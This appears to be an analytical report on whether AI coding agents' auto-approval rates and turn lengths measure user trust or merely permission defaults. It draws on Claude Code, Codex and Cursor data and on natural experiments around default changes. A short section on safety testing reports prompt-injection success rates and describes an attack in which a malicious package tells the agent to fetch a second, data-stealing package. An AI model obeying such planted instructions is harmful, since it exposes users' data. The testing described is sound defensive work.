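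The 27.6 percent attributed to differences between developers may partly reflect default settings, not just how bold or cautious the developers are. Wu and colleagues note that a permission mode usually applies to a whole session or project. If two equally cautious people use products with different defaults, one may report more autonomy than the other for testing, planning and everything else. The analysis would count that as a difference between developers, and it would count the effect of an employer's policy the same way.

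The survey ran for five weeks in August and September 2026 and asked people about the past month or their most recent typical month of work. On August 14, Anthropic began changing the default in Claude Code, which 79 percent of the respondents used. Some respondents may therefore have described their habits under the old default and others under the new one, and it is impossible to tell from their answers which default each person described.

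## Do longer runs and more auto-approval show growing trust?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, found that experienced Claude Code users auto-approve about twice as often as new ones, and that the longest runs had nearly doubled in length. Some readers took this as evidence of growing trust, including Digital Watch in *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. Leaving an agent alone for 45 minutes or turning its prompts off looks like stronger evidence of trust than clicking "yes", which takes a second and may mean little. But prompts were on by default for all these users, and growing trust is only one of several things that would make auto-approval more common among experienced users.

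### Run length from October to January

Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from its public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. It could see individual actions in the API data but couldn't link them into sessions. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, so the figures for turn duration, auto-approval and interruptions all come from there.

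The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat from mid-January and was about 42 minutes in the February report.

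Anthropic suggests two reasons for the decline. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have swapped hobby projects for more narrowly defined work. Neither reason involves trust. If changes in users and tasks could shorten the longest turns in January, they could also have lengthened them in the autumn.

Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain the rise, because it was smooth, with no jump at each new model release. It suggests that power users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements may also have contributed. However, the plotted line is a seven-day average, and users may take weeks to find out what a new model can do, so a smooth rise doesn't rule out an effect of better models. Jellyfish Research did find a jump in its customers' logs. The 99.9th percentile held at roughly 70 to 100 minutes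 with Claude Opus 4.6, then spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption of Opus 4.7 before settling near 90. The new model may not have caused that spike either, since the first people to try it may have been those with the largest jobs.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Their Claude Code turns have the same general shape as Anthropic's, with a great many short turns and a few very long ones:

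| Source | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all interactive sessions | About 45 seconds | About 42 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues, Claude Code sessions | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research, customers' sessions | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

Jellyfish includes idle time, and its formula adds a minute to every turn, so the lowest median it could have found is one minute. The table therefore doesn't show that Jellyfish's customers trust the agent most.

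### Does the clock run while a prompt waits?

Turn durations depend on whether a permission prompt ends the turn, which Anthropic's post doesn't specify. If time spent waiting for approval counts toward the turn, a programmer who goes to lunch with a prompt open could create a 45-minute turn in which the agent worked for one minute, and some of the longest turns would come from sessions with manual approval. If a prompt ends the turn, nearly all the longest turns must come from sessions with few or no prompts. The 99.9th percentile of turn duration would then depend heavily on how many people have turned prompts off.

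In Anthropic's list of reasons why Claude stops itself, 11 percent of stops were to get approval or confirmation before taking an action. That category may include permission prompts, or only questions that the model wrote in its reply.

Waiting also makes turns without prompts longer. In a small sample of its longest runs, Jellyfish found an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another was checking something every ten minutes without producing any output. A long turn shows that nobody stepped in, which is weaker evidence of autonomy than a long stretch of work.

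### Who reaches 750 sessions?

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Anthropic says this gradual shift suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but notes that manual approval was the default, so "part of this transition may reflect users configuring the product to match their preferences".

The end of that sentence attributes those preferences to growing familiarity with what Claude can do, which is close to the trust explanation. But some people may have wanted auto-approve from the first day and taken a while to set it up. Because it was off by default, they would have started using it later even if their opinion of the agent hadn't improved.

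The most experienced users used the product unusually often. The curve covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it 152 days later, so reaching 750 sessions took an average of about five a day. Under the switching rule described earlier, such heavy users gain the most from turning prompts off, even if they trust the agent no more than light users do. Their later sessions also used newer models and newer versions of the product.

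### Four explanations for the rise

Most readers attribute a rise in auto-approval to growing trust. The user sees the agent do well, expects it to keep doing well, and stops checking each action. But users may also switch because they learn that the setting exists, without changing their opinion of the agent. Others may still have doubts about the agent but be tired of answering prompts. Anthropic says users try to avoid "approval fatigue" by using a sandbox or skipping permissions. Finally, if less keen users leave, auto-approvers can make up a growing share of those who remain, even if no individual changes their behavior.

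User departures alone can double the share of sessions that use auto-approve. Suppose 1,000 people sign up, of whom 200 use auto-approve in every session and 800 never use it. If 100 of the auto-approvers and 150 of the others are still active at their 750th session, auto-approve's share has risen from 20 to 40 percent, though nobody has changed a setting.

All four explanations predict a rising curve, so the curve can't tell them apart. They differ in what they predict about individuals:

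| Explanation | When a person switches | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | After good results, and back again after a bad one | Switching has no relation to how well the agent has done |
| Discovery | Soon after learning of the setting | People who saw the setting on their first day switch just as gradually |
| Weariness | After answering many prompts | People who get few prompts switch just as often |
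| Departure | Never | The same people use auto-approve more in later sessions |

The curve's gradual slope isn't evidence of growing trust, because the average would still climb smoothly if every user switched to auto-approval once, overnight, but at different times. Anthropic also smoothed the line before publishing it.

In the Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's report, a commenter suggested splitting the turn-duration percentiles by when people joined, so that an influx of new users wouldn't pull the figures down. This wouldn't remove the effect of departures, because each group also loses its less keen members over time. To remove that effect, Anthropic would have to publish figures for the same people at their 10th, 100th and 750th sessions.

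Skill is another possible explanation, because experienced users may give better instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model rated the user's expertise in each session's task on a five-point scale. Each instruction set off about five actions in novice sessions and 12 in expert sessions. When Anthropic adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model used, each step up the scale goes with 9 percent more actions per instruction. Over four steps, that comes to about 40 percent more, compared with 140 percent without these adjustments.

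Those adjustments don't account for permission mode, so some of the remaining 40 percent could come from experts running agents with fewer permission prompts. But a clear, detailed instruction gives an agent more to do before it needs help, which would lengthen runs under any setting.

The kind of work also changed over those seven months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, while data analysis and writing together grew from about 10 to 20 percent. People may supervise the newer kinds of task less closely, regardless of how much they trust the agent.

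### More auto-approval and more interruptions

People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. Growing trust alone would be expected to reduce interruptions. Anthropic attributes the difference to a change in how people supervise. It says new users approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion described working this way, running Claude Code mostly with permission checks off but often going back to see what it was doing.

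A change of mode could raise the interruption rate without any change in how closely people watch. A user who dislikes what the agent is about to do can refuse it at the prompt in manual mode, but has to interrupt on auto-approve. If auto-approve's share of turns rises from 20 to 40 percent and each mode has a fixed interruption rate, the switch can explain the whole rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 percent of turns only if people interrupt 1 percent of turns in manual mode and 21 percent on auto-approve. A gap that large seems unlikely, so the switch probably explains only part of the rise.

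Longer turns would also raise the interruption rate, because they give users more time to interrupt. If users were equally likely to interrupt in any minute, turns about 1.8 times as long would raise the rate from 5 to 9 percent.

Many interruptions have little to do with distrust. Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32 percent, the largest group, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone.

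Baumann and colleagues found interruptions in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of Claude Code turns, with no clear change over time. The rate was similar whether the agent had written all, some or none of the code that the user finally saved to the project. Users pushed back far more often after a turn had ended, correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure after about 46 percent of prompts. A user who lets the agent finish and then tells it to redo the work isn't counted as interrupting, so a low interruption rate is weak evidence that users were satisfied.

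### Can a default that never changed produce a trend?

Claude Code's default was manual approval throughout the period covered by the February report. If the same kinds of people had kept overriding that default at the same rate, it would have reduced auto-approval by the same amount in October and January. The default could therefore contribute to a trend only if the share of people overriding it changed.

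The default determines which way the trend can go. Suppose 40 percent of users prefer auto-approve, 60 percent prefer prompts, and no one changes their mind. Suppose also that half of new users and all experienced users know how to change the setting.

| Default | Auto-approve among new users | Auto-approve among experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 20% | 40% |
| Auto-approve | 70% | 40% |

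With prompts as the default, the figures match the rise that Anthropic reported, and people appear to trust the agent more as they gain experience. The same people appear to trust it less over time if auto-approve is the default, even though in both cases they are only learning where the setting is.

A growing number of overriders could also lengthen the longest turns. In Jellyfish's data, the 99th percentile is 27 minutes and the 99.9th is 94, so turns 3.5 times as long are a tenth as common. Suppose that long turns in Anthropic's data thin out at the same rate, and that all of them come from auto-approve sessions. Doubling the share of turns on auto-approve would then multiply the 99.9th percentile by

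$$3.5^{\log_{10} 2} \approx 1.46$$

and raise it from 25 minutes to about 36. That is a little more than half of the observed rise to 45 minutes.

Anthropic's figures don't show that the share doubled over time, though. The share was 20 percent for new users and 40 percent for experienced ones, while the rise in turn duration was from October to January. Many new users joined during those months, and they tend to leave prompts on. A large move to auto-approve would probably also have lengthened turns at the 95th percentile, but those hardly changed. Overriding the default may therefore have contributed to the growth of the longest turns, but it is unlikely to account for most of it.

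### How many people had overridden the default by June 2026?

Anthropic reported that in June 2026, two months before auto mode became the default, 49.5 percent of active terminal users had allow-rules and 25 percent of interactive sessions used bypass mode. It also reported that 62 percent of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

Most users had overridden the default at least once, but 38 percent had never used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again". That group could include people who valued the prompts, people who never thought about them, and people who had just installed the program.

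The 49.5 and 62 percent figures include anyone who has ever done these things. A programmer who clicked "don't ask again" once in March still counts in June, even if they answered every other prompt by hand. These shares tend to rise as people run more sessions, whether or not their habits change. The 25 percent figure is a share of sessions, not people. If a tenth of users always started in bypass mode and each ran three times as many sessions as everyone else, they would account for a quarter of all sessions.

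Auto-approval did not necessarily fall between February and June. The February figure, above 40 percent, was for experienced users, while the June figure covers users of all experience levels and records only the mode in which a session started. By June, auto mode had also given people another way to avoid prompts, so some who would have used bypass mode no longer needed it.

The June counts fit people tiring of prompts somewhat better than people discovering a setting. "Don't ask again" is one of the answers in the prompt, so people can choose it without finding a settings menu. The very broad allow-rules described earlier also make more sense for someone who wants the prompts to stop than for someone who has come to trust particular commands. According to Anthropic, permission fatigue had been pushing engineers at Gusto toward bypassing checks entirely. None of this rules out trust, since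 someone can be tired of prompts and still think well of the agent. But Anthropic didn't report what people had experienced just before they changed a setting, which would distinguish fatigue from trust.

### Does the "deployment overhang" measure prompts or caution?

In the February report, Anthropic concluded there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It based this partly on the smooth rise in turn duration and partly on its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

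Anthropic also compared its figures with those of METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than 42 minutes.

METR's five-hour figure is the time a person would need, while the 42-minute turn duration is the time the agent takes, a difference Anthropic acknowledges. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. Speed could therefore explain the entire gap, even if users let the agent do everything it can.

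Anthropic writes that the latitude people grant to models lags behind what the models can handle. "Grant" implies a decision, and users who kept the default may never have made one. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it explained that under the old default "you can't kick off a large task and walk away", because Claude would keep asking for approval. If these approval prompts end turns, some of the gap between what models can handle and what people let them do comes from a setting that Anthropic chose. A user who stays in manual mode because it is the default adds to this gap in the same way as a programmer who has thought about the risks and wants to check every command.

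If the clock runs while the agent waits for approval, the error is in the opposite direction, because the waiting makes turns look longer. The agent's actual working time is then even further below the time it could work.

If waiting time doesn't count towards a turn's length, approval prompts probably matter less for the longest turns, because most of those must come from sessions with few prompts. The size of the job, the speed of the model and the questions it asks are more likely to limit these turns. Separate figures for auto-approve sessions would show how much of the overhang remains without prompts, but Anthropic's post combines all interactive sessions.

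Much of the work people bring to an agent also needs little autonomy. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, the most common specific request was for help understanding existing code, at 18 percent of prompts. If the agent answers such a question in 20 seconds, the short turn doesn't mean the user was restricting it.

Anthropic found that 87 percent of public API actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 percent on the most complex. Approving every step of a large job is impractical, so people may supervise the most complex tasks less closely even if they trust the agent less with them.

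### Runtime and parallel agents in Codex

OpenAI published a larger set of usage figures in June 2026. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared Codex use among personal account holders, business account holders, and OpenAI's own staff. They added up how long all of a person's agents ran in a day, rather than measuring the length of single turns.

On June 11, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had it running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, which requires several agents running at once, and it had grown by nearly 88 percent since April 7. Outside the company, the 99th percentile started much lower and rose by about 25 percent for business accounts and 50 percent for personal ones.

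Outside users and OpenAI's staff differed just as sharply in how much they ran agents in parallel. During one week in June, about two-thirds of outside users never had two agents running at the same time. Only 10.7 percent of OpenAI's staff never did, and 28.6 percent had five or more running at once.

Johnston and colleagues are more explicit than Anthropic about waiting time. They count gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses and drop longer ones, which often mean that the agent is waiting for the user. If the gaps include time spent at permission prompts, this rule can produce odd results. An agent might work for 10 minutes and stop for approval four times. If the user takes 20 minutes to answer each prompt, the runtime is 90 minutes. If the user takes 40 minutes, the rule drops all four gaps and the runtime is 10 minutes. With automated review, the runtime would also be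 around 10 minutes, so an agent that has to wait for its user's approval can appear more autonomous than one that doesn't.

The rule makes the 71 hours more informative because an agent that waited at a prompt all night would add almost nothing to the total. The heaviest users must therefore have had agents that worked for long periods with few stops. But Johnston and colleagues break their figures down by account type but not by permission mode, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between OpenAI's staff and everyone else comes from the mode they use.

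The mode could have contributed a good deal to the 88 percent rise in runtime, which covers April and the weeks that followed. By the end of April, most of the tokens that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app came from sessions in Auto-review mode, which rarely stops for the user. Johnston and colleagues list other things that set OpenAI's staff apart, including training sessions, familiarity with the newest models and no limits on use. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the results as what happens when people have "broad, low-friction access" to capable agents. Fewer approval prompts would also reduce friction, but the paper doesn't measure them.

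The approval setting has less effect on the size of people's requests, because users write a request before any approval prompt appears. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each task would take an experienced person. The share of people with personal accounts who made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent by May 2026. This is better evidence than any runtime figure that people had become willing to hand over large jobs, though people may also ask for more when they know that prompts won't interrupt the work.

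Heavier use could also explain some of the increase. If one request in 100 is that large, someone who makes 10 requests a month has about a 10 percent chance of making at least one, while someone who makes 30 has a 26 percent chance. But requests per person would have to grow about fourteenfold to produce the whole rise from 2.1 percent, so the requests themselves probably became more ambitious.

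## What can be learned when a company changes the default?

Anthropic's February figures were all collected under one default, so they couldn't show how the same users would have behaved under another. In mid-2026 Anthropic and Cursor both made automated review the default, but neither did so for all users at once. Where similar users had different defaults for a while, a researcher can compare them, much as the pension study compared employees hired before and after a new rule. But several other things changed at about the same time, and a researcher could easily mistake their effects for the default's.

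### When Claude Code's default changed

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as a preview that Team customers had to switch on. On August 7, it announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode a week later. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on August 14 that the change had taken effect. Enterprise customers, and people who use the model through the API or another company's cloud, still had to opt in. Anthropic wanted to give administrators time to review the change, and planned to extend it to these customers within about a month.

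According to Anthropic's changelog, a release on September 25 changed the default for sessions that run through other cloud providers or have telemetry (usage data that a program sends to its maker) turned off. Version 2.1.283, on September 28, extended the new default to "every plan and provider", including Enterprise. On October 22, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, starting the following week.

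| 2026 | New sessions that start in auto mode | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Claude Code on Pro, Max and Team | The reviewing model had become free on these plans on August 7 |
| September 25 | Claude Code through other cloud providers, or with telemetry off | |
| September 28 | Claude Code on the remaining plans, including Enterprise | Sonnet 5.5 became the default Sonnet model |
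| Late October | Most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team | On Team, two parts of the apps merged by default on December 1 |

For the apps, Anthropic gave no date for Enterprise and said only that administrators would get an email first.

Developers who had saved a starting mode kept it, and so did companies whose administrators had set one. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the new default also doesn't apply to organizations that use a special configuration for HIPAA, the American medical privacy law. Their sessions still start in Manual mode, and the terminal shows a message explaining how to switch.

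People whose sessions moved to auto mode saw a notice the first time it happened. Those who had saved a different mode in their personal settings were asked once whether they wanted to switch, and declining left their setting unchanged. The notices may have had little effect. In a late November blog post, *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, Ganglani (2026) called the new default one that "almost nobody caught". That is one developer's impression, but if it is right, many people in auto mode never chose it.

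The new default increased oversight for some users. People who had saved bypass mode also got the one-time question, and those who answered "yes" had more of their commands checked. Auto mode also sets aside very broad allow-rules, such as one for all Python commands, and has the classifier review those commands. Nearly half of active terminal users had rules that broad in June. After August, more sessions could therefore run without manual approval even as fewer commands ran without any review.

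### Accounts opened just before and just after August 14

Anthropic's new default applied to existing users' new sessions as well as to new users, whereas the pension rule covered only new employees. Someone who opened an account on August 1 had Manual mode as the default for 13 days, then auto mode like everyone else.

A researcher can still compare accounts at the same age. People who signed up in the last week of July spent their first week under the old default, and people who signed up from August 14 to 20 spent theirs under the new one. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the difference in how many first-week sessions ran in auto mode is the effect of the default. Comparing the groups after the first few weeks instead tests whether starting in Manual mode leaves a lasting habit of closer supervision.

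The July group should exclude people who signed up in the week before the switch. On August 7, Anthropic published its safety results and stopped charging subscribers for the classifier. Someone who joined on August 10 therefore already had free automated review and a new reason to turn it on.

A software fault also makes the August group less useful. According to Anthropic, the first launch after a fresh install started in Manual mode, even for accounts whose default was auto mode, until a release in late August fixed this. In September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still said that the first session after an installation or upgrade could start in Manual mode if the program hadn't yet received its remote settings. If new users run four sessions in their first week and the first always starts in Manual mode, the new default applies to only three of the four. A default that moved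 60 percent of the sessions it applied to would then appear to move only 45 percent of all sessions. People who tried the program once and gave up would never have encountered the new default.

The two groups may also contain different kinds of people. News that Claude Code now interrupts less often could attract customers who dislike prompts and would have chosen auto mode under either default. The mix of new users may also change with school terms and holidays.

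Following existing users across August 14 avoids this problem, because it compares each person with themselves. But any change in their behavior could also be caused by something else that happened in those weeks, including the announcement and the notice in the program. The notice names the new mode and links to instructions for changing it. A before-and-after comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the new default and the new information.

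The new default required a recent version of the program, so people got it when they updated. If each person's sessions changed on the day they updated, rather than when they read the news, the update is the more likely cause. But each update also contains other changes. For example, a version from August added the answer that approves a command and switches to auto mode in one step, which made it easier to leave Manual mode just as fewer people were starting in it.

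### Subscribers and Enterprise customers

For 45 days, from August 14 to September 28, a subscriber's new session started in auto mode and an Enterprise customer's started in Manual. Comparing the two groups directly would mix the default with every other difference between a freelancer and a bank. It is better to compare how much each group changed, a method that economists call difference-in-differences. The following figures are invented:

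| Share of sessions in auto mode | August 13 | September 27 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Team | 30% | 75% | +45 points |
| Enterprise | 25% | 30% | +5 points |

The 5-point rise among Enterprise customers is an estimate of the change that would have happened anyway, through publicity, better models and word of mouth. Subtracting it from 45 leaves 40 points as the estimated effect of the default. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new default.

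Subscribers and Enterprise customers might have diverged even without the change of default, because auto mode had reached the Pro plan only in May and its use there was probably still growing quickly. If the share was already rising 4 points a month faster among subscribers than among Enterprise customers, 6 of the 40 points would have come without the change. Figures from June and July would show whether the groups had been moving together.

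Subscribers also got the classifier free, while Anthropic had only said it planned to stop charging Enterprise customers. Since the classifier uses few extra tokens, this difference probably matters less than who controls the settings. An Enterprise administrator could already make auto mode the default for the whole company. If many did so during those 45 days, these defaults would raise the Enterprise figure, and subtracting it would understate the effect of Anthropic's own change.

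Some of the customers who kept the old default are also missing from the data. Anthropic's *Availability by model provider* explains that telemetry to Anthropic is off by default for people who use Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry or Claude Platform on AWS. Subscribers who had turned telemetry off would otherwise be an excellent comparison group, because they had the same plans as other subscribers but kept Manual as their default until September 25. They kept it because their telemetry was off, which also means that Anthropic gets little usage data from them.

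The change on September 28 allows a second test. If the default caused the gap between the groups, the gap should shrink once Enterprise customers get the same default. The share of sessions in auto mode would be fairly good evidence, because a new model doesn't change which mode a session starts in. Turn duration would be worse evidence, because Sonnet 5.5 became the default Sonnet model in the same release and may work for longer or shorter stretches than the previous one. Subscribers got the new model too, but its effect cancels out of the comparison only if both groups used it equally.

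The reviewing process also changed. For a while, when the classifier denied an action, Claude Code told the agent that the denial covered the outcome it was trying to reach as well as the exact command. An agent that receives this message has less reason to look for another route and may stop to ask the user sooner. Anthropic withdrew the message on October 7, so turns in auto mode could have become longer in October even if the default and the users stayed the same.

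Organizations with the HIPAA configuration kept Manual as the default after September 28, so their use could show how much Enterprise use would have changed without the new default. But they are an unusual group, because people who handle medical records have particular reasons to supervise an agent, and they see the message in their terminal that auto mode is available.

The same data could test how much auto mode increases output. According to Anthropic's announcement, among Team and Enterprise customers who had adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25 percent more pull requests than other people. Those users chose the mode themselves, and the most productive programmers may have been the first to choose it. Suppose auto mode caused the whole difference and the new default raises the share of Team plan users in auto mode from 30 to 70 percent. If a programmer in Manual mode produces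 100 pull requests, the Team plan average should rise from 107.5 to 117.5, or about 9 percent. If it rose by only 2 percent compared with Enterprise, most of the original difference would have come from who chose the mode.

For the Claude apps, the period for a clean comparison is shorter, because a second default changed about five weeks after the new permission default began to push up per-session figures. According to Anthropic's *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience*, ordinary chat and Cowork, which handles longer tasks, became a single feature by default for Team customers on December 1, unless an owner kept the combined feature off. Quick questions and long tasks now start the same way, so a per-session figure could fall in December because the sessions include more quick questions.

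### Cursor's new and existing users

Cursor's change is more like the pension case. Gomes and McPeak explain that when Auto-review launched, it became the default for new users, while existing users kept their run mode and could switch in the settings. Someone who joined the day before the launch and someone who joined the day after could therefore have different modes for months. Comparing users like these is much better than comparing all new users with all existing ones, because existing users have more experience and may have chosen their mode carefully.

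The two groups didn't have quite the same options, because Cursor had stopped offering "Ask Every Time" to new users in May. Some new users may have stayed on Auto-review because they didn't know that an empty allowlist has the same effect as "Ask Every Time".

The pre-ticked box described earlier then switched existing users over too. In a bug report about a version of Cursor built in mid-June, Boudreaux argued that the box should never be ticked by default, and that an approval in one chat shouldn't overwrite a setting that applies everywhere. He also warned that companies might stop using a product that ignores security settings.

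Cursor's staff called the box "an intentional nudge" and passed the criticism on to the team. They also pointed out that Auto-review doesn't run everything, because unknown or risky commands still go through the allowlist, the sandbox and the classifier. Users who wanted no more suggestions could turn them off in a menu on the approval card.

One staff member defended the box in *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, but another said that Allowlist was the right choice for the user whose database was deleted and that Cursor was looking at how the prompt behaved. A second user objected that recent updates had made important controls harder to notice. Another couldn't find the box or the menu, so the advice on turning off the suggestions didn't help every user.

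The ticked box makes existing users a poor comparison group for measuring the effect of Cursor's new default. Suppose that just after the launch, 80 percent of new users and 10 percent of existing users are on Auto-review, a gap of 70 points. If the box then leads half of the remaining existing users to switch, their share rises to 55 percent and the gap shrinks to 25 points. Defaults would have moved people in both groups, new users through the starting mode and existing users through the ticked box, but a researcher who looked only at the later figures might conclude that the default had little influence.

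Counting switches would mislead in the opposite direction. A chart of switches to Auto-review would count at least ten adoptions by the user with the deleted database, who never wanted Auto-review. The number of people who switch back is more informative, but it still understates objections because people have to notice the change before they can reverse it.

### Usage figures since the changes

There are no known usage figures for Claude Code from after August 14, including the share of sessions in auto mode, turn duration, or the number of people who returned to Manual mode. Anthropic gave none in October when it announced the same default for its apps. The 97 percent figure for approvals and the 25 percent figure for sessions started in bypass mode come from the August announcement, so they describe the old default.

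Cursor's published figures on blocks and interruptions come from the week Auto-review launched. They don't cover how often new users kept the default, how many existing users switched to it through the ticked box, or how often chats in the other modes were interrupted. Both companies would have the records for most of these comparisons, but outsiders don't.

### The companies' case for safety

Both companies justify the new defaults mainly on safety grounds, arguing that people who see many prompts stop reading them. Anthropic's tester study is direct evidence for this.

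Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an outside company that tests AI safety, attack the system by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. The second test included some attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from learning the examples.

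Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Auto mode accounts for little of this, because only 0.09 percent of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded in bypass mode, which runs without it. In Codex, 19.03 percent of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review. Auto-review made a much larger difference than auto mode because there were more successful attacks to prevent.

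Willison described an attack that might still get through, in which a malicious software package includes an instruction for the agent to download a second package before running the tests. The instruction looks ordinary, but the second package steals the user's data.

Neither company presents automated review as a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Cursor calls Auto-review a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and recommends Allowlist to anyone who needs strict control. But automated review may well be the safer default for a user who would otherwise approve everything. If so, the companies were right to change the default, even though the change makes their autonomy figures harder to interpret.

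### From approval rates to new defaults

Anthropic used approval rates to help justify each step towards auto mode. In March, it cited the 93 percent rate and "approval fatigue" to explain why it had built the mode, and in August it cited 97 percent when it made the mode the default. Under the new default, more sessions run without manual approval and the agent stops less often, which raises other figures that people read as signs of autonomy. If readers take those figures to mean that users trust the agent more, the figures become a reason to make the next default even more autonomous. This could happen several times without any user's opinion of the agent improving.

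Anthropic interprets the 97 percent approval rate mainly as a sign of inattention rather than trust, but both interpretations are reasons to drop the prompts, since users who trust the agent don't need them and users who approve by reflex aren't protected by them. Only a low approval rate would have supported keeping the prompts, and a low rate is very unlikely when the default setting triggers prompts for mostly harmless actions. In the earlier example where every action triggered a prompt, even a user who refused every doubtful action approved 90 percent.

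Like the high approval rate, the "deployment overhang" in Anthropic's February report can be used to argue for replacing manual approval. Approval prompts may have kept some turns short, so manual approval may have helped to produce the apparently unused autonomy as well as the high approval rate.

The tester study doesn't have this weakness, because its result could have been the opposite. If the testers had refused 95 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier 89 percent, Anthropic would have had good evidence for keeping manual review.

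The approval rate will probably fall under the new default. Auto mode removes most routine prompts, so a larger share of the remaining prompts come from the user's own ask rules or follow repeated blocks by the classifier. Users may well refuse these more often. Someone who compared the new rate with the old 97 percent could then report that trust was falling, even though longer runs in the same months seemed to show that it was growing.

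So far, Anthropic has documented only the first half of this loop, from approval rates to a new default. It has not cited longer runs since August as a reason for further autonomy. When it extended auto mode to its apps in October, it referred to tests it had carried out before the August change and noted that the published data were specific to Claude Code.

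## How can the effect of a default be separated from trust and reliability?

Whether the default's effect needs to be separated depends on the question. Suppose a company's security team wants to know how many commands its agents ran last month without a person checking them. An unchecked command can delete the same files whether it ran because the developer trusted the agent or because the developer had never opened the settings menu. Correcting the count for the default would therefore misstate the company's risk.

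The best argument for treating the default as part of autonomy is Anthropic's statement, quoted earlier, that autonomy is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". A footnote adds that autonomy emerges from a deployment rather than being a fixed property of a model, and that the product's design is one of the things that shape it. If autonomy means this, a measurement that removes the default's effect no longer describes the product people use.

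That argument works for exposure to risk, but Anthropic's February report also treats the gradual rise in auto-approval as a sign of growing trust. The auto-approval rate depends on the default, users' trust and the agent's reliability, so the rate alone can't show how much each contributed. The default is therefore a confound when the rate is used to draw conclusions about trust or reliability.

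Even researchers studying exposure may need to know which users chose their mode. A programmer who deliberately turned prompts off may also have made a backup or given the agent a separate copy of the project, while one who kept the default may not know there are risks to guard against.

### Randomly assigning the default

A company could randomly start half of its new accounts in Manual mode and half in auto mode, and let everyone switch. With enough accounts, the two groups would be similar in trust, experience and tasks, so a gap in their use of auto mode would be the effect of the default. Researchers wouldn't have to assume that the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, as they must when comparing subscribers with Enterprise customers. The experiment could also be small. With 1,000 accounts in each group, if 30 percent used auto mode under one default and 85 percent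 under the other, the 55-point gap would be accurate to within about 4 points.

*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) describes an experiment of this kind at Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. The researchers randomly assigned 949 employees a default contribution of either 0 or 5 percent of salary to a new savings account. Employees could change the rate by contacting the human resources department, even by text message. Two months later, when almost all switching had stopped, participation was 40 percentage points higher in the group with the 5 percent default.

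The lottery was public, so employees had little reason to take their default as advice from their employer. A new user of Claude Code would probably take the preset mode as Anthropic's recommendation, and assigning modes at random without telling users would leave that influence in the result. Telling half of each group that their mode was assigned at random would show how much of the effect comes from the apparent recommendation.

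The same experiment could measure how a mode affects turn duration. In the earlier example of products A and B, auto-approve's share was 50 percentage points higher on B, and the average turn was 3 minutes longer. Dividing 3 minutes by 0.5 gives 6 minutes, which is how much auto-approve lengthens the turns of default-followers. This works only if the default affects turn duration solely through the mode. If the auto group also saw a message encouraging them to try larger jobs, the result would include the effect of the message as well as the mode.

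Groups given different random defaults are harder to keep separate in software than in a payroll system. Programmers compare settings with colleagues and read guides that describe a single default, so users would soon learn that others had started differently. Assigning defaults to whole companies instead of individual accounts would reduce this problem, but many employers set the mode themselves. A developer that considers one mode safer, as Anthropic considers auto mode, may also be unwilling to start half its new users in the other.

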